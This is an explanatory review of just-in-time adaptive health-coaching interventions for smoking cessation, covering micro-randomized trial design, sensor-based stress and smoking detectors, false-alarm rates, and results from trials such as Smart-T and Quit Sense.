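# What adaptive health-coaching trials show about AI that intervenes on human impulses

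## How just-in-time health coaching works and how it is tested

A just-in-time adaptive intervention, or JITAI, is a program that repeatedly uses current data about a person to decide whether to offer support and what kind. Most of these programs run on a phone, sometimes with data from a watch or chest sensor. Health researchers build them for people who want to stop smoking, drink less, change what they eat or sit less. The support is usually small, such as a notification suggesting a breathing exercise or a walk, and the program aims to send it when it is most likely to help. In many trials, the program decides at random whether to send each message. These trials are among the few studies that compare what happens when a machine intervenes on a human impulse with what happens when it does nothing.

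### One decision at 6 pm

Suppose a woman quit smoking four days ago and has just left work at 6 pm. The app she installed to help her quit must either send her a message now or leave her alone. Inbal Nahum-Shani and colleagues describe the usual components of this choice in *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health*, a framework paper in the Annals of Behavioral Medicine (2018), and much later work uses its terms.

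In that vocabulary, 6 pm is a decision point, a moment when the program chooses whether to act. Designers have to decide how often these points occur. MARS (Mobile Assistance for Regulating Smoking), a ten-day study, had six a day, about two hours apart. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* (Zhang, Dziak and colleagues, 2025) uses MARS as its running example. *MCMTC* (Nahum-Shani, Dziak and Wetter, 2022) describes a hypothetical smoking app with four decision points a day, each right after a short survey on the phone. Researchers call such surveys, which people answer several times a day during ordinary life, ecological momentary assessment (EMA).

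Besides using the survey answers, the hypothetical app tracks the phone's location minute by minute to work out whether its owner is driving. A decision rule then turns the data into an action. If she reports a strong urge to smoke and is not driving, the app sends a prompt that suggests a brief coping strategy; otherwise it sends nothing. Sending nothing counts as an action. This option distinguishes a JITAI from a reminder that goes off at set times, and the trials depend on it because they usually compare sending a prompt with sending nothing.

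Real programs are often cruder than the name suggests. Guan, Amara and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Participatory Precision Health With Co-Designed Recommendations*, reviewed 61 JITAIs for people aged 10 to 25. Most relied on users' self-reports and typically intervened when a symptom crossed a threshold. Decision points commonly came once a day or after a particular event. Some programs use a learning algorithm to adjust the rule as results come in, but the algorithm is still limited by the data it receives. Karine and Marlin (2025), in *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States*, give the example of an exercise program that uses location, weather, temperature and recent activity. It cannot detect that a user has flu or a sprained ankle, so it may keep suggesting walks.

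The remaining parts are the long-term and near-term outcomes, which papers in the field mostly call "distal" and "proximal". The long-term outcome is the result the program is meant to achieve, which in MARS was seven consecutive days without smoking by week 12. The near-term outcome is what researchers measure minutes or hours after a prompt. In MARS, it was whether the person had used any self-regulation strategy, such as a mindfulness exercise, in the hour after the program sent a prompt or withheld one. The designers expect that people who use more strategies will eventually smoke less, but the near-term data alone cannot confirm that hypothesis.

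Some near-term outcomes are even less directly related to the goal. In *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence*, a 2026 trial protocol, the outcome is whether a person logs a meal within two hours of a reminder. This measures engagement, meaning use of the program itself, and a person can log every meal without changing how they eat.

### Why the timing matters

A lapse is a single return to the behaviour a person is trying to stop. It often leads to relapse, the slide back into the habit, which one research society's guidance defines as seven consecutive days of smoking after a period of abstinence. Perski, Kwasnicka and colleagues (2023), in *Within‐person associations between psychological and contextual factors and lapse incidence in smokers*, reviewed 61 EMA studies of people trying to quit. According to the earlier research they describe, the risk of a lapse rises and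 falls within the same person over time, and a lapse tends to happen within about 11 minutes, during an intense craving set off by a cue. The Australian quit-smoking service iCanQuit gives a similar timescale in *How to control smoking cravings*, which says a craving usually lasts 10 to 20 minutes.

Cravings this short can start and end between surveys. If the woman's app checks on her at 6 pm and again at 8 pm, a craving that starts at 6:40 can be over by 7, whether or not she gives in to it. A check every two or three hours will miss most such episodes unless the urge happens to coincide with a survey or the program can predict it. This is the practical argument for sensors, which can take readings continuously without asking the user questions.

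Craving alone is usually not enough to cause a lapse. Perski and colleagues note that several conditions typically have to occur together, such as a craving brought on by stress while cigarettes are within reach, and that which combination leads to a lapse differs from person to person. MARS participants were therefore asked two yes-or-no questions at each usable decision point: were they experiencing a negative emotion, and were cigarettes available to them?

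A JITAI is worth the trouble only for a problem that changes quickly. Nahum-Shani and colleagues contrast it with an ordinary adaptive program, which might wait two weeks, find out who has smoked in the past seven days, and offer those people extra counselling sessions. Checking every two weeks is enough to tell whether the current plan is failing, but too slow to help with an urge that passes within minutes.

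Each message also interrupts whatever the person is doing. An app that buzzed every 15 minutes would reach people during nearly every craving, but it would be intolerable. Designers therefore want to send messages only at risky moments, so the program has to identify those moments accurately.

### Vulnerability and receptivity

The 2018 framework sets two conditions for a well-timed message. Vulnerability is a state in which an unwanted behaviour, such as a lapse, is likely soon. Receptivity is a state in which a person is able and willing to take in and use support. Ideally, a message arrives when both conditions hold. A woman craving a cigarette while driving, for example, is highly vulnerable but not receptive, because a mindfulness exercise on her phone would dangerously distract her.

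Stress is a harder case because a simple rule in the software can't exclude it. In *Sense2Stop*, the protocol for a smoking trial, Battalio, Conroy and colleagues (2021) hypothesize that stress raises the risk of smoking and also interferes with thinking, making people less receptive to help. If they are right, the woman at 6 pm may be least able to take in the message when she most needs it.

To compare prompts sent in stressed and calm moments, the protocol called for 75 smokers to wear a chest band that records heartbeat and breathing. An algorithm on the phone would use these readings to label each minute "probably stressed" or "probably not stressed". The program would then send prompts to do a stress-management exercise at randomly chosen minutes of both kinds, around two and a half to three a day. The team predicted that prompts would help more in stressed minutes, when people are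 vulnerable, than in calm ones. The opposite prediction is also reasonable, because someone who practises a breathing exercise on a quiet afternoon might have it ready for a bad evening.

A designer could also keep the timing and ask less of the person. MARS compared prompts recommending a low-effort strategy with prompts recommending a more demanding exercise in the app. A tired, irritable person might manage the low-effort strategy, but testing whether she does requires a trial that can measure what happens at single moments.

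### Two kinds of trial

In a group trial, the familiar design, researchers randomize each person once, to the program or to a comparison, and compare outcomes later. For example, they might randomly give 200 smokers the app and 200 a leaflet, then count how many in each group are not smoking six months later. If the trial is large enough and few people drop out, the difference between the groups is the effect of having been given the app. Anyone deciding whether to offer the program at all needs to know this effect.

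The group trial provides very little information about the 6 pm decision, though. By month six, each person in the app group may have received hundreds of messages, some useful, some ignored and some perhaps harmful, and the trial measures only their combined effect. Comparing people afterwards by how many messages they received would not solve this if the program sends more messages to people who are struggling, because those who received the most could have worse results even if every message helped.

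The micro-randomized trial addresses that problem by randomly assigning each person, again at every decision point, to get a prompt or no prompt. Predrag Klasnja and colleagues introduced the design in 2015, in *Microrandomized trials*, and Zhang and colleagues count more than 80 published studies that have discussed or used it since. In the worked example from Nahum-Shani and colleagues, the program surveys the person about her urge to smoke, checks that she is not driving, and then gives her a 50% chance of getting a prompt. The researchers record whether she lapses in the next three hours. They then compare the lapse rates with and without a prompt, pooled over all participants and days, and the difference is the average effect of a prompt.

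Because the coin flip doesn't depend on how she feels, the moments with a prompt and the moments without one are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. The researchers can then split the data to see whether the prompt helps more when the urge is strong than when it is mild, or whether it helps in week one but does nothing by week four. A trial uses the second comparison to detect habituation, which is a weakening response to a prompt caused by repetition. A group trial that measures people only at the end cannot make that comparison.

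The design also produces a lot of data from few people. The main MARS analysis covered 99 participants over eight days with six decision points a day, which comes to 4,752 decision points. Some were unusable because the program did not randomize when a participant was driving or had switched the phone to privacy mode, and because people skip surveys. Zhang and colleagues point out that skipped surveys can bias the results. If people under stress are less inclined to follow a suggestion and also less likely to answer the survey that asks whether they followed it, the remaining data over-represent the moments when people followed the suggestion, and the estimated effect comes out too high.

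A micro-randomized trial cannot show whether the program as a whole has helped people after six months, because every participant gets a similar mixture of prompts and silence and there is no group without the program to compare them with. Zhang and colleagues describe two stages, optimization and then evaluation. Researchers first use micro-randomization to work out how to build the program, then run a group trial to see whether the finished version does better than a comparison. A good result three hours after a prompt is therefore a reason to run the group trial, but it cannot replace it.

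*App-Based Smoking Urge Reduction Intervention for Young Adults* (Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, 2025) is a protocol for a study that combines both designs. The team plans to enrol 160 smokers aged 18 to 30. Participants first log their smoking for 14 days so that the team can map where and when each person tends to smoke. For the next 30 days, half of them receive up to three messages a day when they enter one of their own high-risk places. Each message is randomly chosen to suggest a way of tackling the urge, suggest noticing and accepting it, or just thank them for completing a survey. The near-term outcome is the strength of the urge up to 15 minutes later. The other half only fill in surveys, and the team compares the two halves on cigarettes per day at intervals up to six months.

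With the same number of people, the micro-randomized design can detect much smaller effects than the two-group comparison. Eighty participants receiving three messages a day for 30 days yield 7,200 randomized messages, enough by the team's calculation to detect an effect on urges of about a tenth of a standard deviation. For the comparison between the two groups of 80, the team planned around a difference in cigarettes smoked of about 0.65 of a standard deviation, more than six times as large, so the trial could easily miss a real but modest long-term benefit. Because the comparison message, a thank-you note, still makes the phone buzz, this micro-randomized trial tests the content of the message, whereas MARS also tested whether to interrupt at all.

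### People who asked to be interrupted

Like the woman at 6 pm, who wants to quit and installed the app herself, the people in these trials want to quit and have chosen to take part. Sense2Stop accepted only smokers who said they were willing to quit for at least 48 hours. They gave consent, and on the day they quit, staff were to tell them that prompts would arrive from time to time. Each prompt had a "Cancel" button. Thrul and colleagues require participants to be planning to quit within 30 days and to pass a three-question quiz on the consent form; anyone who fails it four times cannot join. Participants can earn up to $228, mostly for answering surveys.

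The prompts in these studies support a goal the participant has already declared, against an impulse she has said she would rather not act on. She knows who is sending them and why, and she can stop them. These conditions make the trials fairly easy to justify ethically, but they also limit what the results can show. The trials measure how people respond to help they signed up for, and people who never asked for it might respond quite differently.

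Researchers therefore need evidence on three questions about these programs. Can a program infer from surveys and sensors that a person needs help now, early enough to matter? Do prompts keep working after people have seen dozens of them, or do they fade or even backfire, so that people do more of the unwanted behavior than they would have without the prompts? And how much of what researchers have learned from people who consented to take part and declared a single goal, to quit, applies to users of a general-purpose AI assistant, who may only want to draft an email?

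## Can sensors and surveys tell when a person needs help?

The simplest way to find out whether someone badly wants a cigarette is to ask, and most just-in-time adaptive interventions do. An answer can reveal things that a phone's sensors miss, such as a sprained ankle or an argument at work. But asking takes time. Hernandez, Wetter and colleagues (2021), in *Smoking Cessation Using Wearable Sensors*, the protocol for a trial in Florida, estimate that each survey takes three to five minutes, and a lapse can follow a craving within about 11 minutes. People also don't always know the answer. Stone, Essery and colleagues (2024), in *Presenting and Evaluating a Smartwatch-Based Intervention for Smoking Relapse (StopWatch)*, quote a smoker who did not usually notice a craving before lighting up.

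A phone can track location without asking its owner any questions. Many smokers light up in the same few places, so a phone with a record of those places can send a prompt when its owner returns to one. But Stone and colleagues note that apps such as Quit Sense, which uses location in this way, rely on smokers to log their cigarettes to build that record. Location alone also can't distinguish a good day from a bad one at the same place. For that, a program needs some measure of the person's state. Both Sense2Stop and the Florida trial used an algorithm called cStress, which estimates stress from heart activity and breathing.

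### How cStress labels a minute as stressed

A chest band records the electrical signal of the wearer's heart and the expansion of the chest. *Collecting High-frequency Mobile Sensor Data for Long-lasting Research Utility* (Kumar, 2017), a set of slides by one of the developers, describes how the software processes these data. It first discards stretches where the band was loose or the signal was too poor to use. It then finds the spike that each heartbeat makes in the heart signal and measures the time between consecutive spikes. It also uses the chest's expansion to mark each breath, and drops any breath shorter than 0.9 seconds or longer than 12.5 seconds.

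A pulse that is normal at rest for one person may indicate stress in another, so the software rescales these measurements using the wearer's own average and spread. It then summarizes each minute in a few numbers. *Dynamic models of stress-smoking responses based on high-frequency sensor data* (Hojjatinia, Daly and colleagues, 2021) lists four of them: the mean and 80th percentile of the time between heartbeats, and the mean and median of the ratio of in-breath to out-breath.

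A classifier turns the numbers into a probability that the minute was stressful. It is a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two groups of examples. Hovsepian, al'Absi and colleagues (2015), in *cStress*, trained it on 21 people whom they put under stress in a laboratory with public speaking, mental arithmetic and a cold pressor test, which usually means holding a hand in icy water. A "stressed" label therefore means that the wearer's heart and breathing resemble those of people doing these tasks.

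Exercise interferes with this method because a brisk walk also speeds up the heart. cStress gives no reading while the wearer is physically active, and the heart needs time to settle afterwards. According to Kumar, discarding the active minutes and the two minutes after each bout removed 57.7% of the data. Modelling how the heart rate recovers reduced the loss to 30.1%.

Minute-by-minute readings fluctuate too much to act on, so the software looks for episodes in which the probability of stress rises and then falls. It divides the area under that curve by the length of the episode to get a "stress density", then classes episodes above 0.44 as stressful, those below 0.29 as calm, and those in between as "unsure". On laboratory data, these cut-offs gave at least 95% precision (the share of alerts that are right) and 95% recall (the share of real events detected, also called sensitivity). In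 daily life, they produced 1.5 stressful episodes a day, 2.7 unsure ones and 28.3 calm ones. The number of stressful episodes depends heavily on the cut-offs chosen. Using only 0.29 moved the unsure episodes into the stressful group and nearly tripled the daily count, to 4.2.

Working with episodes also delays the prompt. *From Markers to Interventions* (Sarker, 2016), a dissertation from the same laboratory, describes two times when the program could intervene. It can wait until the probability has come back down and then judge the whole episode, or it can act earlier, at the peak, using only the data from the rise.

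In a second laboratory study, with 26 people, cStress detected 89% of the stress and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. During a week of ordinary life with 20 people, it matched their own reports of stress 72% of the time. *Continuous Detection of Physiological Stress with Commodity Hardware* (Mishra, Pope and colleagues, 2020) found a similar drop with a cheaper, off-the-shelf sensor. The sensor's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector, reached 0.87 in the laboratory and 0.66 in the field. These scores were on par with those of clinical-grade equipment, so better electronics would probably not close the gap between laboratory and field.

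Some of the gap may come from the self-reports used to check the sensors. Researchers know who is stressed in a laboratory because they caused the stress, but in the field they have only the wearer's self-report, which can be unreliable. Sarker compared cStress with the self-reports of 38 drug users and found that the five people with the worst agreement had also answered the stress questions very inconsistently. When a sensor and its wearer disagree, there is usually no third measurement to show which is right. Averages also hide large differences between people. Among smokers who had just quit, agreement between cStress and self-report ranged from an F1 of 0.36 for one person to 1.00 for another, with a median of 0.65. A trial that uses one stress detector for everybody will time prompts well for some participants and almost at random for others.

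### Detecting the cigarette itself

Smoking is a more definite event than stress, and detecting it would let a program step in after the first cigarette, before a lapse becomes a relapse. But puffs are hard to detect because they are brief and, in someone who is quitting, very rare. Kumar counts about 2,000 hand-to-mouth gestures and 10,000 breaths in ten hours of sensor wear, while a first lapse produces only six or seven puffs of three to four seconds each.

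puffMarker, the detector used in both smoking trials, combines two signals. Motion sensors on each wrist pick out gestures that bring the hand to the mouth, and the chest band shows what the breath was doing at that moment. Lifting a coffee cup can look like lifting a cigarette, but it does not usually come with a smoker's inhalation. The software therefore checks the angle and rotation of the wrist together with the length of the in-breath and out-breath and how fast the chest expands.

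In *puffMarker*, Saleheen, Ali and colleagues (2015) trained the model on 40 hours of data from six daily smokers. It recognised 96.9% of puffs, with a false-positive rate of 1.1%. At 2,000 gestures a day, that rate would produce 22 false puffs, about three times the number of real ones. The solution is to ignore isolated puffs. In the version Hojjatinia and colleagues describe, the software reports smoking only when it detects at least four puffs within five minutes, which smoking a cigarette easily produces but stray gestures seldom do.

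Saleheen and colleagues then tested puffMarker on people who had just quit. It correctly identified when the first lapse happened for 28 of the 32 people who smoked within three days. Among 28 people who stayed abstinent, it raised one false alarm for every six days of wear. These are good results, but they depend on a chest band and two wristbands that few people would wear for long.

StopWatch needs only an ordinary smartwatch. Its software filters out small movements, extracts features of the arm's motion, and uses a decision tree to recognise smoking gestures. When it detects a cigarette, the watch vibrates and shows a supportive message or a count of the day's cigarettes. In an earlier validation, the system detected 78% of smoking episodes. Stone and colleagues also report that 88% of detections were really smoking, which they call "specificity" but is actually precision.

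Researchers mailed StopWatch, a smartwatch system that detects smoking and then sends a message, to daily smokers who wanted to quit. Eighteen people wore it for two weeks and reported back. Twelve thought the messages came at an appropriate time. Six complained of inaccurate detections, although most participants had one false alarm or none and two had a great many. One wrote, "False positives made me think of smoking." For 11 of the 18, an overnight charge did not last the day, and the watch could not detect smoking once its battery died. The study measured whether people would tolerate StopWatch, and it cannot show whether they smoked less because of it. The system is designed to send its message after a person lights up, which may help to stop a second cigarette but is too late for the impulse behind the first.

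### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

To help before the first cigarette, a program has to predict a lapse, and lapses are rare enough that even a fairly accurate detector can give mostly false alarms. As an invented example, suppose a smoker is awake for 16 hours, or 192 five-minute windows, and a lapse is close in four of them. A detector with 80% sensitivity catches an average of 3.2 of those four. If its specificity is 95%, it also gives false alarms in 5% of the 188 safe windows, an average of 9.4. That makes 12.6 alerts a day, of which about one in four is correct.

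| Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 3.2 | 9.4 | 25% |
| 100% | 95% | 4.0 | 9.4 | 30% |
| 80% | 99% | 3.2 | 1.9 | 63% |
| 50% | 99% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 52% |

Catching every risky window would help little, because nearly all the errors come from safe windows. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but designers usually do this by requiring stronger evidence for an alert, which makes the detector miss more risky windows, as in the last row. Limiting the number of prompts does not solve the problem. If a program sends only three a day, chosen at random from the 12.6 alerts, on average fewer than one will fall in a risky window.

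The invented share of risky windows, about 2%, is realistic. *Using Intensive Longitudinal Data Collected via Mobile Phone to Detect Imminent Lapse* followed 92 smokers through the first week after quitting. Of the 4,005 surveys they completed, 108 (2.7%) fell within four hours of a first lapse. A program that always predicted "no lapse" would have been right about 97% of the time but would never have prompted any help.

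An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader also knows what share of moments are risky. *Smartphone movement data can reliably predict smoking lapses and cravings* (2026) reports that a deep-learning model using only a smoker's phone movements predicted smoking in the next five minutes with 85% accuracy, against 63% for a traditional approach. That is a large improvement, and it requires only the phone the smoker already carries. But if the model were right 85% of the time in both risky and safe windows, it would produce 3.4 true alerts and 28.2 false ones in the invented day, so only about one alert in nine would be right. To judge such a model for use in a JITAI, a designer needs to know how many false alarms it raises on a day when the person doesn't smoke, a figure that Saleheen and colleagues gave for puffMarker.

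### What happened when a trial relied on detection

A cut-off strict enough to prevent false alarms can also stop the detector from triggering. This happened in the Florida trial, which Vinci, Sutton and colleagues (2025) describe in *Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation*. The 38 participants smoked about 15 cigarettes a day, were 49 years old on average and wanted to quit. They got nicotine replacement and brief counselling, and wore a chest strap with electrodes and a sensor on each wrist for two weeks, starting four days before their quit day. Learning to use the equipment took about an hour.

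The plan was to randomize prompts in four kinds of moment. cStress would detect whether negative affect (feelings such as anxiety, guilt and irritability) was high or low, and puffMarker would detect whether the person was smoking. As soon as the software detected distress or smoking, it would randomize whether to send a prompt. It would do the same at one randomly chosen calm moment and one randomly chosen smoke-free moment in each two-hour block. Most prompts were short mindfulness exercises, such as noticing where in the body you feel your breath, and the rest were messages of encouragement. After about half of these randomizations, the person received a survey about how they felt.

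The detection failed even though the team had tested the app extensively. Participants completed six surveys after detected distress and five after detected smoking, less than 2% of the total. The stress algorithm's threshold was too strict, and the software's settings for the orientation of the wrist sensors did not match how the sensors were set up. This mismatch disabled a detector that had found 28 of 32 first lapses in its developers' own study, which shows that an algorithm's published accuracy applies only when the rest of the system works.

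Vinci and colleagues dropped the 11 surveys and analysed only the moments labelled calm or smoke-free. Even those labels were doubtful, as the team acknowledges, because software that misses distress will label distressed moments calm. So the analysis compares prompts with no prompts at more or less arbitrary times of day. It doesn't test whether a prompt helps someone who is upset or has just smoked, which was the reason for using sensors.

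The main analysis covered only 16 of the 38 people, those who had worn the sensors on at least eight of the 14 days and completed at least 60% of the exercises. The team compared nine survey measures with and without a prompt in three periods: before the quit day, after it, and in the final week. The only significant difference among the 27 comparisons was in the final week, when negative affect averaged 1.98 on a five-point scale after a prompt and 2.07 without one. Craving did not differ significantly in any period.

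Vinci and colleagues suggest that the exercises work better with practice, which would explain why the benefit came late. This is possible, and would be the opposite of habituation, but the difference is less than a tenth of a point, in a subset of participants chosen for their diligence. The team used a stricter significance threshold than usual, 0.014, but made 27 comparisons. If the prompts did nothing and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one such result would still be about one in three. The comparisons overlap, so that figure is rough. A third of the 38 participants were abstinent ten days after the quit day, but everyone had nicotine replacement and counselling and there was no comparison group, so the trial can't show how much the prompts contributed.

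### How much warning stress gives

Even if the detection had worked, a stress-triggered prompt could still have failed if people smoked before it reached them. Nakajima, Lemieux and colleagues, in *Using novel mobile sensors to assess stress and smoking lapse*, found that heart rate and cStress each predicted lapses, which is some evidence that stress is the right thing to monitor. The delay between the stress and the cigarette is harder to determine.

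Hojjatinia and colleagues tried to estimate how stress affected smoking in 45 of the 75 smokers in Sense2Stop. They used data from the three days before the quit day, when participants were still smoking freely. For each person, they fitted a model linking cStress readings to the cigarettes that puffMarker detected, then simulated ten minutes of continuous stress to see how the odds of smoking would change.

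The odds rose in all 45 models, but the timing differed. In 12 people they rose at once and then fell sharply. In 10 they rose after a delay of around 7 to 12 minutes and then fell. In 13 they rose after a delay but did not fall sharply, and in five they rose twice. In the remaining five the odds dipped at first and rose later, perhaps because these smokers resisted for a while.

For the 22 people in the first two groups, the team thinks a prompt may come too late, and suggests teaching coping skills in advance or using other warning signs, such as location. The 18 whose risk rose more slowly, with or without an initial dip, might have time to respond. The detector's built-in delays make a late prompt more likely, because a program that waits for a stress episode to subside before judging it can't help someone who reaches for a cigarette in the first minute.

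These groups are suggestive at best. The researchers sorted the response curves by eye and had too little data to test the models on days not used to fit them. Participants averaged under 14 hours of usable readings over the three days. cStress and puffMarker also both use the breathing signal, so an unusual breath could register as both stress and smoking. Someone who has decided to quit may resist smoking for longer than someone who is free to smoke, which would leave more time for a prompt.

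*AI-Driven Urge Regulation Assistant (AURA)* (Antoni, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing wearables mostly react once smoking has begun, and that little work has examined whether wearable data alone can reveal a craving beforehand. The project is still at the design stage, with interviews of ten smokers and ex-smokers. Three of the first four interviewees doubted that a smartwatch could detect cravings accurately.

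### Reaching people who don't answer

A well-timed warning doesn't help if the person can't attend to it. Sarker's dissertation studied receptivity through availability, which is easier to measure and is based on how quickly people respond to a phone prompt. Thirty participants wore sensors for a week and completed 2,717 surveys. Sarker counted a person as unavailable when they took longer than about two minutes to respond. A model using 30 measures, including location, mood, activity, stress and time of day, predicted availability with 74.7% accuracy on data where guessing would score 50%. Detailed location was the most informative measure. People were least available at work and while driving, and most available when walking outside.

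The last finding points to a possible limitation of cStress, which gives no reading during physical activity. If walking counts as activity, the program cannot tell whether people are stressed when they are readiest to respond. Availability is also a weaker condition than receptivity, since someone who taps on a survey within two minutes may not be willing to stop and do a breathing exercise.

The same circumstances that make people hard to reach also cause missing data. Someone in the middle of an argument is unlikely to stop and rate their mood, and someone who has just given in and smoked a cigarette may not want to report it. Sarker found more stress during the day than in the mornings and evenings, and for many people the day is also when they are at work and least available. Study rules also create gaps, as in the Florida trial, where the phone held back surveys while participants were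 driving or exercising, or when the sensor signal was poor. No one knows how many of the missing answers would have reported a craving.

The gaps also affect the lapses a detector learns from. The study of 4,005 surveys excluded another 54 smokers, more than a third of those it might have used, because their first lapse could not be dated or the evidence of their abstinence conflicted. The remaining 92 were people whose lapses were easy to date, so a model trained on them may do worse with people who hide or forget theirs.

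Zhang and colleagues point out that data missing in a trial will probably be missing in the finished program too, so designers need an explicit rule for what the program does when someone doesn't answer. When MARS participants skipped the two questions about their mood and access to cigarettes, any low-effort prompt they received came from the set written for people who had reported no negative emotion and no cigarettes at hand. The app in effect treated a missing answer as a sign that the person was calm. A designer could just as reasonably treat an unexpected missing answer as a warning sign, though this would cause more false alarms.

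### A risky moment may be the wrong moment to prompt

Even a perfect lapse detector, with no gaps in its data, would leave open whether a prompt does any good. Risk is the chance that someone will lapse if the program stays silent. The benefit of a prompt is the difference between that chance and the chance of a lapse if the prompt is sent:

benefit = P(lapse with silence) − P(lapse with a prompt)

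A person's risk of lapsing can be highest when a message is least likely to help. Suppose a smoker in a bar with friends has a 40% chance of lapsing, and a message on the phone lowers it to 38%. At home on a dull evening, the same smoker has a 12% chance, which a message lowers to 6%. A program that targets the highest risk would send its prompts when the smoker is at the bar, where 100 prompts would prevent two lapses on average. The same 100 would prevent six on dull evenings at home. These numbers are hypothetical, but the pattern is plausible if strong urges and social pressure make people less receptive to advice, as stress may.

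The studies behind the detectors cannot show whether a prompt would reduce the risk of a lapse. Saleheen and colleagues collected their lapse data from people who received no prompts, so the data can only help estimate the risk without a prompt. More participants or better sensors would make that estimate more precise, but estimating the risk with a prompt requires a micro-randomized trial that covers the risky moments.

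Dempsey, Liao and colleagues (2017) worked out in *The Stratified Micro-Randomized Trial Design* how to run such a trial when risky moments are scarce, a problem they met while helping to plan a smoking-cessation study. Most minutes of a smoker's day are not stressful, so a program that randomized every minute at the same low rate would send nearly all its prompts during calm minutes. Their design sets separate rates for minutes classified as stressed and not stressed, so that a participant gets an average of 1.5 prompts a day in each state. The near-term outcome is the share of the following hour that the person spends stressed.

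Randomly withholding some prompts is also useful once a program is running, because it shows how often the program's warnings are right. When a prompt works, the predicted lapse doesn't happen, so a correct warning looks the same in the records as a false alarm. More effective prompts therefore make the detector seem less accurate. Its accuracy can be measured only from the times it detected a risk but the program sent no prompt, by counting how often a lapse followed.

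## Trials that compare groups over months

Detecting a risky moment is useful only if people end up smoking, drinking or overeating less. Group trials measure directly whether they do, weeks or months after people start a program. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation in Low-Income Adults* (Hébert, Kendzor and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the better trials, which tested Smart-T, an app that sends a message after every short phone survey. The trial enrolled 454 smokers whose household income was at most twice the US federal poverty line. Their average age was 52, and they smoked about 18 cigarettes a day. Each set a quit date one week ahead and received four weeks of free nicotine replacement, with more on request.

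The researchers randomly assigned 225 of them to Smart-T and 229 to QuitGuide, a National Cancer Institute app with advice, a quit plan and tools for tracking cravings and mood. Smart-T estimates the risk of a lapse from the survey answers and picks one of more than 400 messages to match. Before the quit date, it sends level 0 messages about motivation and planning. After that date, people at low risk get level 1 messages, which reinforce abstinence or give general advice. People at high risk get level 2 messages, which suggest ways to cope with the trigger they just reported. The app also asks users whether they will use nicotine gum or a lozenge right now, and they agreed 53.5% of the time. Level 3 messages follow a lapse and encourage users to return to abstinence.

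The trial's results also include level 4 messages, which the description of the app doesn't mention. These messages encouraged abstinence on days when people were smoking. They made up 29% of the 74,830 messages sent, compared with 2% for level 3. Many of Smart-T's messages therefore went to people who had already gone back to smoking, which is a different task from preventing a lapse.

Level 2 accounted for another 38%, so "high risk" was common. Smart-T's rule for judging risk came from the earlier study of 4,005 surveys, in which fewer than 3% of surveys fell within four hours of a first lapse. The two percentages measure different things, but many level 2 messages must have reached people who were not about to smoke. These false alarms made little difference in Smart-T, because a person at low risk would have received a message anyway.

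### One extra quitter for every 16 users

The main outcome was whether participants, 26 weeks after their quit date, had gone the previous seven days without smoking. They had to report this and then confirm it by blowing into a carbon monoxide monitor while the phone's camera checked their identity. The researchers counted anyone who did not supply a result as a smoker.

| Verified abstinence at 26 weeks | Smart-T | QuitGuide | Adjusted odds ratio (95% CI) |
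|---|---|---|---|
| Past seven days | 16.4% | 10.0% | 1.81 (1.03 to 3.18) |
| Past 30 days | 14.7% | 9.2% | 1.75 (0.97 to 3.14) |
| Since the quit date | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.97 (0.99 to 3.92) |

The difference of 6.4 percentage points in the first row means about one extra quitter for every 16 people given Smart-T instead of QuitGuide. That is a worthwhile effect for a cheap app, if it is real, but the estimate is very imprecise. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 12.6 points, or from one extra quitter in several hundred users to one in eight. Smart-T had 37 quitters and QuitGuide had 23. With one fewer quitter in the Smart-T group, the simple comparison would not have reached significance.

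The results on the 30-day and continuous measures were not statistically significant, although their odds ratios are about the same size as the first measure's. Their intervals are wide because fewer people met the stricter definitions. These results do not contradict the main one, but they add little to it because largely the same quitters appear in all three rows.

Across both groups, 129 people reported a smoke-free week at the end, but only 60 had a breath test result to confirm it. Trials that rely on self-report alone may be counting many smokers as successes.

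### What Smart-T had that QuitGuide lacked

Both groups answered the same surveys on the same survey app, could earn the same money for answering, and could order free nicotine replacement. The trial therefore controls for the effect of being asked about cravings several times a day, which might change behaviour by itself. Few trials in this field make such a careful comparison. But the two apps it compared differed in much more than timing.

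Smart-T had little control over when it sent messages. A message followed every completed survey, whatever the person answered, and the study fixed the schedule for most surveys. In the first five weeks there were up to five surveys a day: a morning diary, an evening diary and three at partly random times. By week 15 only the evening diary remained, an hour before bedtime. People could also start a survey themselves to record a cigarette. Smart-T chose which message to send but could not choose to send none, an option that usually distinguishes a JITAI from a scheduled reminder.

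Payment also affected how much help each group saw. Participants could earn up to $449 over the 27 weeks for completing scheduled surveys, but nothing for self-started surveys or for using either app's features. Smart-T users saw a message each time they completed a paid survey, or about 330 messages per person. QuitGuide users had to open a second app, unpaid, to see any advice. The 156 QuitGuide users whose records the team could match opened it a median of three times in six months. The result could therefore mean that messages work better when they suit the moment, or only that hundreds of messages work better than an app people rarely open. Smart-T would probably also lose some users if its surveys were unpaid.

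Nicotine replacement is another possible explanation. In the Smart-T group, 62.2% ordered more of it, compared with 40.2% of the QuitGuide group, and those who ordered did so more often. The average across everyone assigned was about 1.6 extra orders per person for Smart-T and 0.7 for QuitGuide. Smart-T had a button for ordering and kept suggesting gum and lozenges. It also had a button for calling a counsellor, which 81% of users pressed at least once. The finding that Smart-T did better still stands, because the app itself led people to the nicotine and the counsellor, but both features weaken the case that well-timed coping messages were responsible. Hébert and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the trial to isolate the effects of the program's parts.

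### Quit Sense and the missing saliva samples

There is a stronger case that Quit Sense, an app for people quitting smoking, chooses when to intervene. In the trial protocol, *Randomised controlled trial of a just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI)*, Naughton, Brown and colleagues (2021) argue that people rarely use an on-demand craving tool more than once, so an app has to offer help without being asked. Before the quit date, the user logs each cigarette along with her mood, stress, urge to smoke and company, and the phone records her location. When she has smoked somewhere more than once, the app draws a virtual boundary around it. After the quit date, if she spends at least five minutes in one of these places, the app decides whether to send advice based on the time of day and how often she used to smoke there. It decides again every three hours while she remains. The app sends these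 triggered messages at the full rate for 28 days and less often over the next two months, then stops.

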